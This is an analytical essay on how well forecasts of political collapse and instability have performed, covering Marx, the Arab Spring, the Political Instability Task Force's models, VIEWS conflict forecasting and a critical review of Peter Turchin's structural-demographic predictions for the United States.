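Writers have predicted the end of capitalism for more than 150 years, for several incompatible reasons. Karl Marx thought competition would force firms to spend more and more on machinery, although in his theory only labour creates profit. He defined the rate of profit as

r = s / (c + v)

where *s* is the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages, *c* is spending on machines and materials, and *v* is wages. If *s* equals *v*, a firm that spends as much on machines and materials as on wages makes 50%. If it spends four times as much on them as on wages, it makes only 20%. Falling profits would bring worse crises, while large factories would teach workers to organise, and eventually they would take over.

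The formula alone doesn't prove that profits must fall, because better technology also makes machines cheaper, which holds *c* down. Marx listed this among the forces that counteract the fall. The political half of the prediction did worse. Communists took power mainly in poor farming countries such as Russia and China, and most communist states later brought back private business. In the rich countries where Marx expected revolution, workers won the vote, unions and pensions, and governments learned to limit bank panics and slumps.

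Later writers also predicted the end of capitalism, but for different reasons. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism's success would destroy it, as managers replaced entrepreneurs and educated critics turned the public against business. He added that a century is a short run in such matters. In 2014 the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argued that capitalism would collapse because it lacked an organised alternative. In his view, unions and socialist parties had saved it from its own excesses, and their defeat left it to decay from debt, inequality and slow growth, with nothing ready to replace it.

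Private owners and hired workers still produce most of the world's output in 2026, so capitalism has not ended in any ordinary sense. Marx predicted that workers would abolish private ownership of industry, so the growth of taxes and welfare since his time does not fulfil his prediction. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein made a more testable prediction in 2013. He said the system would break down within three or four decades, so he will have been wrong if it is still intact after 2053.

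### The collapses that specialists missed

Forecasters who expect institutions to last can be just as wrong. Between January 2011 and February 2012, uprisings removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011), the political scientist Gregory Gause wrote that the vast majority of academic specialists on the region had been as surprised as everyone else. They knew the regimes were deeply unpopular and faced serious economic and demographic problems, but many had concentrated on explaining why these regimes had survived for decades while dictatorships elsewhere fell.

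*Did Middle East Studies Miss the Arab Spring?* (2011) summarises the three things that Gause thought his colleagues had neglected. The first was the relationship between armies and rulers. Specialists had stopped paying much attention to Arab armies after the coups of the 1950s and 1960s, and assumed that they would defend their governments. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies refused to save their presidents, but most of the Syrian army fought for President Bashar al-Assad, whose religious minority supplied a disproportionate share of its officers. The second was economic reform, which enriched people close to the rulers and angered many others without creating a class that would defend the regime. The third was the sense of a shared Arab identity, which helped the protests spread.

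Protest can spread between countries, which matters for any forecast that treats them separately. If each of twenty Arab states had a 0.5% chance a year of losing its ruler to a revolt, and the revolts were independent, four or more would lose their rulers in the same year about three times in a million years. Someone could therefore have judged each country's average risk correctly and still have greatly underestimated the chance of several revolts in one year.

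Other scholars think Gause was too harsh. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab Uprisings* lists earlier research on street politics, civil society and new media. *Unrest in the Arab World* argues that the long survival of these regimes was a real puzzle and worth studying. Both points are fair, but specialists had studied protest without concluding that it could soon bring down a government.

Later events have supported Gause's point about armies. In Algeria and Sudan in 2019, generals removed long-serving presidents after mass protests. In Bangladesh in August 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled after the army declined to suppress the crowds. But an army's loyalty is more useful for predicting what will happen once a large protest begins than for predicting whether one will begin.

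By 2023 Assad had won back most of Syria, and the Arab League had readmitted his government. Rebels attacked in late November 2024 and took Damascus on 8 December. Lynch (2024), in *The Arab Uprisings Never Ended*, wrote that his fall shocked the world because many people had assumed he would hold on to power, however violently or tenuously.

Assad had brutal repression and strong foreign allies, two of the things that had helped regimes in North Korea and the Gulf survive despite forecasts of their collapse. But by 2024 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, Israel had badly damaged the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and many Syrian soldiers were too poorly paid to fight. Outside support can keep a weak government in power for years, but it can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the country. Forecasters need to measure repression and foreign support beforehand and say how much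 would be enough to save a regime, because it is easy to credit them after a regime has survived.

### When is "not yet" a fair defence?

An American official, Frederic Hof, called Assad's government a "dead man walking" in December 2011, but it lasted thirteen more years. The same forecast looked foolish in 2020 and better in 2025. Hof was right that the government could not survive without help, but planning for its early fall would have been a mistake.

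D'Eramo's *American Decline* quotes a *New Yorker* writer's remark that a new book on American decline must first explain why the previous ones were wrong. Phenomenal World (2026) asks whether such forecasters will always be wrong, "or just early". We can answer that question with a hazard rate but not with an undated forecast.

Suppose that each forecaster below was only 60% confident of a collapse within the stated period, and that the risk of collapse was the same each year. The 60% is generous to Chang, who called the end inevitable. Thirty years is a guess at what Shambaugh meant by "perhaps decades".

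| Forecast | Period | Implied annual hazard | Chance of surviving to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, CIA panel, 1997 | 5 years | 17% | 0.5% |
| China, Chang, 2001 | 10 years | 9% | 10% |
| A Gulf monarchy, Davidson, 2012 | 5 years | 17% | 8% |
| China, Shambaugh, 2015 | 30 years | 3% | 71% |

The first three forecasts are hard to defend by saying that collapse has not come yet, because survival this long would be surprising if the stated risks had been right and had continued. Shambaugh can fairly use that defence, but only because he predicted so little about the near future. If China's true risk of collapse were 1% a year, it would have had a 90% chance of lasting from 2015 to 2026, so its survival barely helps distinguish his view from a much less pessimistic one.

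A forecaster can also say that something temporary, such as foreign aid, has delayed the collapse. That is reasonable if the forecaster gives a lower hazard while the aid lasts and a higher one after it stops. A forecaster who says instead that the pressure is still building should state a higher hazard for the next decade than for the last, and accept a worse score if nothing happens. When Chang moved his date to 2012, he did argue that the risk had risen, because the conditions behind China's long boom had gone: the government had reversed its reforms, the global boom had ended in 2008 and the population was ageing. The party survived 2012 too, which should count against that argument.

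One country still yields only one outcome, so the best test would cover many countries. Suppose a theorist names twenty regimes and gives each a 5% chance of collapsing each year, when the usual rate is 2%. Over ten years, about eight should collapse if the theory is right, and about four if they collapse at the usual rate. If only two fell, that would be strong evidence against the theory, which implies less than one chance in 250 of two or fewer collapses. The regimes should come from several regions, since neighbours may fall together, as they did in 2011, or survive together.

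## Can statistical models tell which states will fail?

A statistical model is easier to score fairly than forecasts like Chang's and Davidson's, because it rates every country every year, including those that nobody is worried about. The best-known models come from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whose work the CIA funded. It began as the State Failure Task Force, and its first report, in 1995, relied on a country's level of democracy, openness to trade, and infant mortality rate.

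### The Task Force's model

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the group's best-known model in 2010, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode could be a civil war, a mass killing by the state or an "adverse regime change", which usually meant a steep move from democracy towards dictatorship. The collapse of a central government and the contested breakup of a federation also counted, so the 141 include the end of the Soviet Union. Peaceful transitions to democracy did not count. Instability is therefore broader than breakdown, since a government can fight a civil war for years and remain in power.

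New episodes began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 yearly observations, so the Task Force borrowed a method that medical researchers often use for rare diseases, in which they compare patients with similar healthy people. For each country in sub-Saharan Africa where instability began in 1969, for example, it randomly picked three others in the region that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. Matching by region and year meant that a model could not score well just by predicting more instability in Africa than in Europe. The sample contained 117 onsets and 351 stable cases, and the researchers repeated the analysis with two more random sets of stable cases.

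They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

- The type of regime, in five categories.
- Infant mortality, compared with the world average that year. The odds of instability were almost seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.
- Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries. This multiplied the odds by 22, but only 11 onsets met the condition, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 142.
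- Severe discrimination by the state against a minority. This roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no clear effect on regime change.

Income, inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports had no significant effect once the model included these four variables. Infant mortality is closely related to poverty, so this result doesn't show that poverty is irrelevant.

The model gives each country a score, and the researchers set the cut-off for a warning so that the error rate was the same for onsets and stable cases. It classified just over 80% of each correctly. An earlier model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which included income, population and mountainous terrain, classified 71% correctly on the same data. The matched design made the task easier than real forecasting, because a stable case had to remain stable for four years after the year of the data. This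 excluded countries where instability began slightly later.

### Why half-democracies with factions stood out

Regime type was the strongest predictor. The researchers classified regimes by how openly people compete for the top office and how freely citizens take part in politics.

| Type of regime | Description | Odds of instability, relative to full autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for power and little political freedom, as in North Korea | 1 |
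| Partial autocracy | Either competitive elections or broad participation, but not both, as in Jordan | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but with flaws in their fairness or in political participation | 6.2 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, with politics divided into hostile blocs | 36.9 |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections with open, settled participation, as in Costa Rica | 2.7 (could be chance) |

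If a full autocracy had a 0.3% chance of instability in a given year, an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism would have about a 10% chance, though the true figure could be as low as 4% or as high as 23%.

Factionalism here means polarised, uncompromising competition between blocs that pursue narrow group interests, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s. Goldstone and colleagues reasoned that most governments have far stronger armies than any rebels they face, so a united regime can defeat an insurgency, and rebels succeed when divisions among the elite have paralysed the state. This argument partly resembles Goldstone's earlier theory of revolutions, and the description of factional politics as winner-takes-all is similar to Linz's account of presidential elections.

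The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the finding was partly circular. The people who code factionalism take into account low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model might be using small-scale violence to predict large-scale violence. The Task Force answered by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. If factionalism had only been a sign of existing unrest, its effect should have shrunk, but it barely changed.

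The definition of adverse regime change creates another problem. Most such changes are falls of at least six points on a 21-point scale of democracy, and a full autocracy is usually too near the bottom to fall that far. This may help explain why partial democracies with factions had 157 times the odds of an adverse regime change, but it can't explain why their odds of civil war were also 28 times higher.

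### What 80% accuracy means

When events are this rare, a model with 80% accuracy will give mostly false warnings. Among 160 countries with an onset rate of 2%, about three will become unstable and 157 will not. A model that classifies about 80% of each group correctly will give warnings for two or three of the unstable countries and about 31 of the stable ones, so only about 3 of its 34 warnings will be right. For half of the warnings to be right, the model would have to classify more than 98% of the stable countries correctly while still identifying 80% of the onsets.

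The Task Force's own test gave almost the same result. It imagined an analyst who ranked all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, using data from two years earlier and a model fitted only to the years before the forecast. Treating the riskiest fifth as warnings gives these totals:

| Group | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
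| All others | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

More than nine in ten warnings were false alarms, yet instability was about 24 times more common in the riskiest fifth than elsewhere.

Among all countries from 1995 to 2004, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets of instability in about 125 observations, or 11%. In the paper's matched sample, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable, but this figure is easy to misread because the researchers built the sample so that one case in four was an onset.

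Many of the false alarms were probably early rather than baseless. A country that stays on the list for nine years and becomes unstable in the ninth counts as eight false alarms and one hit. An annual risk of 11% compounds to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten, close to what Goldstone and colleagues estimated for countries that entered the riskiest tenth. Such a list is more useful to an aid agency planning for the next decade than to an embassy deciding whether to evacuate staff next year.

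The test was only partly out-of-sample. The analyst's model used only earlier data to weight the four predictors, but the researchers had chosen those predictors by studying the whole period to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The other four onsets were late additions to the data. Three of them fell in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

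### The model after 2004

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues reassessed the model over other periods. They found that its predictive power varied substantially and had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that the Task Force had used for its test. The model did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings did not account for the whole decline, though they are a plausible cause of some of it, because they happened in autocracies and the model rates full autocracies as safe. Two other models had similar problems. One forecast armed conflict, and the other, which Chenoweth had helped to build, forecast nonviolent uprisings.

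Chance may have contributed to the peak. A model that catches 70% of onsets in the long run would catch at least 18 of 21 about one time in twelve. Bowlsby and colleagues instead concluded that the causes of instability change over time. They also warned against treating a model's successful predictions as proof of the mechanism behind it.

This model may have suited the 1990s because partial democracy with factionalism was then an unusually good marker of fragile governments, if Terry is right about the weak democracies that foreign pressure created after the Cold War. This marker would be less useful once most of those governments had fallen or stabilized.

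The original model also became impossible to run because its data on discrimination have not been updated since 2009, as Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They built a replacement from data that are still available, covering 109 onsets of instability between 1976 and 2017. They started with the best single predictor and added others one at a time, stopping when another no longer improved the forecasts significantly. The final model had only three predictors: the Task Force's five types of regime, infant mortality, and the number of years since the last episode of instability.

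The estimated risk rose with each year of stability, whereas Lindy's Law would suggest that it should fall. Baillie and colleagues suggest that a country that has just emerged from a conflict may lack the people and resources to fight another, but they don't claim that stability itself causes instability.

The researchers scored the model by its average precision. To calculate this, an analyst reads down a list of countries ranked from riskiest to safest. At each country that became unstable, the analyst notes what share of the countries listed up to that point, including that one, became unstable. The score is the average of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate of instability, which was 0.02 here. The model that forecast one year ahead scored 0.108 on the years before 2000, which the researchers had used to build it, and 0.078 on 2000 to 2015,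 which they had set aside. The later score is still about four times what a random ranking would get.

Baillie and colleagues took this as a sign that the forecasts would remain reliable, because the later score fell within their expected range of 0.04 to 0.18. But a score only twice as good as chance would also have fallen within that range. The model also tended to predict too many onsets among the riskiest countries, perhaps because instability had been declining worldwide.

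Adding variables did not help. A method that could choose freely from the same candidate variables selected 11 on average, a different set each time, and scored only 0.038 on the later years. With about 100 onsets to learn from, a complicated model easily fits coincidences as if they were causes.

The three-variable model makes it easy to see why a country is on the list. For the Central African Republic in 2002, it gave a 30% chance of instability within two years, and a coup followed in 2003. If the country had been a full democracy with the same infant mortality and history, the estimate would have been 3%. The researchers warn that this comparison is uncertain because few full democracies are that poor.

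### Forecasts of regime change

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the chance that a country will fall at least one step within two years on a four-step scale of democracy: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. The forecast averages three machine-learning models that draw on more than 400 variables. In tests covering 2010 to 2019, it had an average precision of 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that used only the base rate.

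That is far better than the models of instability, but the task is probably easier. V-Dem classifies countries using its own ratings, which often decline gradually, so a country with a falling rating just above a cutoff is an obvious candidate to drop below it. A revolt or civil war can start without such warning. The predicted event is also milder, since it includes dictatorships that stop holding elections as well as democracies that end.

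The forecasts on the project's website stop at 2023, so they can't show whether the models would have anticipated the American decline of 2025. V-Dem (2025) warned about the United States when it presented that year's democracy report, but it was responding to events already under way. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026) lists ten countries that had newly started to backslide. Six were in Europe and North America, including Italy, Britain and the United States. The Task Force's predictors would have ranked most such countries among the least at risk, although its model covers more drastic events than backsliding.

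### Continuing wars and new ones

The leading public system for forecasting violence is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed with Uppsala University. It publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), the system correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. For 2026 it forecast the most deaths in Ukraine (28,300), Palestine and Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). The ten countries with the highest forecasts all had armed conflicts already in 2025. Because wars tend to continue, VIEWS needs to do better than a forecast that repeats the previous year's list, which would also get many countries right.

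The VIEWS team's forecasting contest shows how hard this is. PRIO (2024) reports that 13 teams entered 23 models, which forecast conflict deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 before anyone knew the outcome. In February 2025, PRIO announced that the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was leading for both countries and smaller areas. That benchmark projects recent deaths into the future. In an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change, according to Hegre et al. (2025), and even sophisticated ones failed to predict outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

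Several newer models do well without any information about politics or the economy. The model described in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only the location and timing of past violence, yet it ranked future conflicts better than the 2020 version of VIEWS. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that a similar model almost matched the best version of VIEWS over 36 months and beat it over the first three.

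Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, gave their model data on both recent violence and slow-changing structural features, and measured what each contributed. For forecasts up to a year ahead, recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas mattered most, and the structural features added little. Those features may still affect war. A weak state, for example, may be why a region has been violent for ten years, but if the model already has data on that violence, adding data on the state's weakness improves the forecast little.

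Maps of the forecasts also show this dependence on recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, using squares about 55 kilometres wide. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Schincariol's model, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such squares. But it begins by marking areas where people died in the previous 12 months, so it isn't designed to find a war in a new place.

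VIEWS acknowledged in slides on an earlier version of its system that the system predicted too little violence where conflict was just beginning. When it forecast 30 to 100 deaths over the next year, the actual number was between 30 and 200 in 90% of cases. Only about half of the countries with a forecast of three to ten deaths had any.

Part of the reason is how the system measures error. According to the slides, the developers tune it to minimise the squared error in the logarithm of deaths, which stops a few huge wars from dominating the score. Suppose that two of 100 peaceful countries will each have a war with 1,000 deaths, and that nobody can tell which two. The average is 20 deaths per country, but the forecast with the smallest squared error on a logarithmic scale (after adding one to each figure, because zero has no logarithm) is about 0.15 deaths for every country. The model would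 be working as designed, but a reader would see no warning of either war.

Forecasting the probability of a war separately from its size avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal which two countries are in danger. A peaceful country has no recent violence to extrapolate from. Forecasters can watch for rising tension in the news or go back to slow-moving features such as regime type and infant mortality, which produced about 13 false alarms for every correct warning even in the Task Force's best decade.

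## Did Turchin's 2010 forecast of unrest in the United States come true?

In February 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had taken up the mathematical study of history, predicted that the United States would become less stable over the next decade. He relied on structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone had set out in a 1991 book on the revolutions of the early modern world. The Task Force, by contrast, ranks rich, full democracies with low infant mortality, such as the United States, near the bottom of its list of countries at risk.

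### Too many workers and too many candidates

The theory divides society into the general population, the elites and the state. When the supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, wages fall behind output, and landowners and employers keep more of the gains. More people become rich or educated enough to seek high positions, but the number of those positions grows slowly. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the system and recruit followers among people whose living standards have fallen. If the government is also in debt and distrusted, it has little money or support to resist them.

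Turchin and Korotayev treat competition within the elite as the most important cause of instability. Falling living standards often contribute, but in their account restoring them does not end the instability until elite overproduction has also reversed.

They list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Russian Revolution. Because the list includes only crises, it can't show how often the same pressures built up without a crisis following. *Crises Averted* (2025), a study involving several of Turchin's collaborators, examines four societies that avoided crisis through reform, including early republican Rome and England in the mid-19th century. A fair test of the theory would need a full count of such cases. Predicting a crisis also doesn't reveal how it will end. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) compared 168 past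 crises in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* and found that their consequences, such as civil war, epidemics or reform, were largely unpredictable.

### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone combined the three kinds of pressure into one number, and Turchin adapted it to the modern United States. The Political Stress Indicator (PSI) is a product:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Part | Formula | What raises it |
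|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/*w*) × urban share of the population × share aged 20 to 29 | Low relative wages, large cities, many young adults |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*) | Low elite incomes, many elites, few government posts |
| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (public debt/GDP) × (1 − *T*) | High debt, low trust in government |

The relative wage, *w*, is a worker's wage divided by GDP per head, so it can fall even while pay rises. *ε* is the average income of the elites divided by GDP per head. *e* is the elites' share of the population, *s* is the number of government employees per inhabitant, and *T* is the share of people who trust the government.

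Multiplying the three parts magnifies simultaneous rises. If each part rises by 30%, the PSI becomes 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times its old value, whereas an average would rise by only 30%. A fall in one part can also offset rises in the others. If the first two parts rise by 30% but the government reduces its fiscal distress by 40%, the PSI hardly changes. However, there is no obvious level at which a crisis begins, and the formula doesn't convert pressure into a probability.

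Turchin and Korotayev did not measure elite numbers and incomes directly. They calculated both from the relative wage. In their model, the elites' share of the population grows whenever *w* is below a fixed level, *w*₀:

d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

Here *μ*₀ sets the speed of upward mobility. The elites then divide whatever the workers do not receive, so that

*ε* = (1 − *wλ*)/*e*

where *λ* is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the formula for EMP gives *e*²/[*s*(1 − *wλ*)]. Doubling the elites therefore quadruples EMP if nothing else changes, because there are twice as many candidates for office and each has half the income. It also means that one series of wage data drives two of the three parts. When both rise together, they don't provide two separate pieces of evidence that pressure is growing.

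### The forecast and its window

The journal *Nature* asked several scientists what they expected of the coming decade. Turchin answered that western Europe and the United States would probably go through "a period of growing instability". In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he already had a working model and that its results for the United States frightened him. His letter had to be very short, and he didn't publish the details of the model until 2013. The PSI curve that he and Korotayev later published uses data up to 2011, so it can't be exactly the one he had when he wrote to *Nature*.

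It is also not entirely clear whether the forecast came from the PSI or from a 50-year cycle. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, counted 1,590 violent events and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Adding another fifty years gives 2020 without calculating the PSI. Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, an early response to the letter, described it as an argument about a predictable 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast rested on the PSI alone and that they expected the cycle only to make matters worse. They also advise against predicting violence by counting the years since the last outbreak. Three peaks are little evidence for a cycle, and there was no peak around 1820, when the cycle would have predicted one. The blog Overcoming Bias argued at the time that the pattern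 should only mildly raise expectations of unrest around 2020.

Later accounts also give different periods for the forecast. The sentence in *Nature* was about the decade after 2010. Turchin wrote in 2017 that the forecast had been about the 2020s. Chan (2020) wrote in *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem*, published in *Time* in June 2020, that Turchin had predicted upheaval "beginning around 2020". A forecast of rising pressure with a peak near 2020 could fit all three versions, but unrest at almost any time from 2010 to 2029 would then seem to confirm it.

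### A tenfold rise in protest

In 2020, Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast against data up to 2018 from an archive of yearly events in more than 200 countries. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots in which more than 100 people used physical force. In the United States, both had fallen to very low levels after the late 1960s, then rose roughly tenfold after 2010. Demonstrations were now about five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. Britain, for which Korotayev and three colleagues had published a similar model in 2017, followed the same pattern.

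Turchin correctly forecast that unrest would rise. Riots in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The data stop before the vast protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and including these events would have strengthened the result.

But Turchin did not specify how to measure instability or how much it would increase, so a 20% rise would also have counted as a success. Suppose the theory implied a 90% chance of some increase, and someone without a theory put the chance at 50%. The rise then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1.8. If that person had instead trusted the downward trend and put the chance at only 30%, the odds would triple. The fact that the rise was tenfold doesn't add to the evidence for the theory, because Turchin had not predicted its size.

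He and Korotayev also chose the measures when the decade was almost over. Turchin's own database counted only events in which someone had died, but the 2020 assessment included peaceful marches. It left out the archive's counts of revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in mature Western democracies to show a trend. That is a good statistical reason, but the omission removed the events closest to state breakdown, which the theory was built to explain. The American government survived the decade, and power changed hands on the constitutional date in January 2021.

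Changes in news coverage may account for part of the rise, since the archive depends on press reports, and phones and websites made small protests easier to notice. Turchin and Korotayev knew the archive had biases and compared its riot counts with those in Turchin's database. The two sources showed the same broad trends, but the comparison ended in 2010, just before the increase they wanted to measure.

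The most serious difficulty is that unrest rose similarly in France, Italy and Spain, although nobody had fitted the model to them. Turchin and Korotayev found the resemblance after 2010 remarkable because earlier peaks had come at different times in different countries. The resemblance supports the forecast, which mentioned western Europe, but weakens the explanation. If each country's wages, elites and debts determined its unrest, the timing should have varied as it had before. A sudden rise in several countries at once looks more like the effect of something they shared, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed, or the example of the Arab uprisings. The PSI leaves out such foreign influences, as Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge.

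They were also marking their own forecast. Their data and code are public, though, and this allowed an outsider to check the model.

### Did the United States produce too many elites?

Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, replaced the model's calculated elite figures with observed data. In the model, elite incomes peak around 1987 and fall steeply as more people compete for them. In census data, the share of income going to the richest fifth of households rose steadily. The number of households with incomes above $150,000 also rose, as the theory predicts, but the number of law students per inhabitant was flat until 2009 and then declined. When Georgescu put the household figures into the formula, the PSI stayed flat from the 1960s to 2020, because rising incomes cancelled the effect of the growing number of high-income households.

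This shows that the model's steep rise depends on its assumptions about elites. It doesn't rule out elite overproduction, because a household in the richest fifth is comfortable but hardly part of a ruling class. A fixed threshold of $150,000 will also count more households as elite whenever the whole country gets richer. Turchin has used other measures, and *Age of Discord II* lists the largest fortunes relative to the typical income, the cost of an elite education and polarisation in Congress. These don't depend on his wage formula, but polarisation is close to the conflict that the theory is supposed to predict, which is similar to the objection to factionalism in the Task Force's model.

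Georgescu also disputed the cause of the fall in relative wages. According to the research she used, automation accounted for 63% of the variation in wage changes among 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, and the supply of labour for only about 11%. If that is right, the PSI may have risen for a reason the theory does not include.

Turchin had defended this part of the theory before Georgescu's study appeared, in *Why Theory Is Important*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. He cited the Harvard economist George Borjas, who holds that an increase in the number of workers lowers wages. Both claims can be true, since more workers might lower wages somewhat while machines lowered them more. Alexander had also checked whether Turchin had picked only the data that suited him. Turchin answered that the theory had determined his choice of variables, and that the United States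 was an out-of-sample test because he had published the general predictions in 2009. This reasonably answers the charge of picking data, but Turchin adapted the theory to industrial societies before he applied it to America, and he already knew how American history had gone.

In her last test, Georgescu regressed yearly American demonstrations on relative wages, debt, distrust and the share of young adults, which together explained about 18% of the variation. She had to leave out the two elite variables because they were almost perfectly correlated with wages. The low share explained counts less against the theory than it might seem to, because the theory is about change over decades and triggers cause much of the variation from year to year. The longer pattern is harder to reconcile with it. Turchin told VICE in 2020 that the structural trends had been going the wrong way since about 1980,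 yet unrest fell for most of the next thirty years. The riots of the late 1960s came before those trends began, and Turchin explains them mainly by the 50-year cycle, which is not part of the theory.

### The thresholds of 2017

After several people challenged him to give numbers, Turchin published *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* in January 2017. It set two thresholds for a five-year period: more than 100 violent events, counting only those in which somebody died, and more than five deaths per million inhabitants. He wrote that the theory would be wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025.

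Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reported that the latest five-year count had "just exceeded" 100 and called the prediction fulfilled. The margin was very small. His source, Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, listed 107 events from January 2020 to December 2025, and only 100 of them came after 19 July 2020. Two entries, dated 15 and 16 March 2020, each record four deaths in Springfield, Missouri, and probably describe the same shooting. Another entry is a workplace shooting in Milwaukee, which the database classes as terrorism.

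The threshold may also have been easier to reach than it seemed. A commenter on the 2017 post estimated that mass shootings alone already accounted for about 70 qualifying events every five years. The same number of events is also a lower rate of violence per person than it was in 1970, because the population has grown from about 205 million to 340 million.

The 2026 article does not mention the threshold for deaths, and the United States fell far short of it. Five deaths per million people is about 1,700 deaths, so 107 events would have had to kill 16 people each on average. The first seven events of 2020 killed between one and five each. Outside the Beltway's *The Numbers Regarding Political Violence in the US* quotes a narrower count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which found that 81 people were murdered in politically motivated attacks between 2020 and September 2025.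 The Association of Health Care Journalists reports a much higher rate, with 96 deaths from terrorism and targeted violence in the first half of 2025, but five years at that rate would still produce fewer than three deaths per million.

Turchin had warned in 2017 that deaths are an unstable measure, because one large attack can dominate the total, and that modern medicine saves many people who would once have died. Those are good reasons not to abandon the theory over this result, but they don't justify reporting one threshold and leaving out the other.

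Other figures suggest that some kinds of political violence have increased. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* notes that Turchin's database lists seven assassinations for 2020 to 2024, more than at the peak of the 1960s but only half as many as in the late 1860s. *Political Violence Overview 2026* (Kleinfeld, 2026) cites a 34.5% rise in terrorism and targeted violence between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. But the Cato Institute denies that the country is suffering a wave of politically motivated terrorist killings.

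Most of the recent attackers acted alone, as Turchin acknowledges. This fits poorly with a theory in which frustrated elites organise angry crowds. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst who says that the killers share no political agenda and that many of their acts are not coherently political. CSIS's *Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* (2025) calls the risk of civil war negligible and predicts sporadic attacks by lone gunmen instead. If this description is right, the count of events has risen without much of the collective conflict it was meant to measure.

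### Revolution, Japan and twelve more countries

Turchin's later forecasts about the United States are harder to test. In his 2023 book *End Times*, he wrote that the country was in a revolutionary situation that could become a full revolution or be defused by skilful leaders, and one of those outcomes was almost bound to occur. He now writes in *A Chronicle of Revolution* that events have settled the question and that America is in a revolution. V-Dem still classed the country as an electoral democracy in 2026, despite the powers that Donald Trump has taken from Congress, so Turchin's claim holds only if a revolution does not require the old regime to have ended.

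His work on other countries is more promising. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, calculated a stress index for Japan from the 1990s onwards and projected it to 2050 under several scenarios, with and without reforms. They plan to check the results after ten years. Japan is a useful choice because it is very different from the United States, the case that made the theory famous. The test will be strict only if the researchers can tell which scenario Japan followed without looking at how much unrest it had. Otherwise, if the scenarios vary widely enough, one of them will fit almost any outcome. Turchin's group is also preparing forecasts for twelve contemporary states. If they publish a measure, a period and a probability for each, the theory will finally have a record that includes failed forecasts as well as successful ones. So far, most new applications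 of the theory have explained events that had already happened. For example, *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) used it to explain the Chilean protests of 2019.

### Rival models

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder dispute the prediction of a looming crisis. Their model of the United States, Sweden, India and China leaves out elites and education. They use it to estimate whether governments will be able to pay for pensions and health care as the working-age share of the population shrinks. That share will fall by about 15 percentage points in China between 2010 and 2050, but by four at most in the United States, which can also borrow cheaply because foreigners want dollar bonds. They forecast a fiscal crisis in China between 2029 and 2050 and stability in Sweden and the United States,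 although American politicians will have to find more money for pensions in the 2030s.

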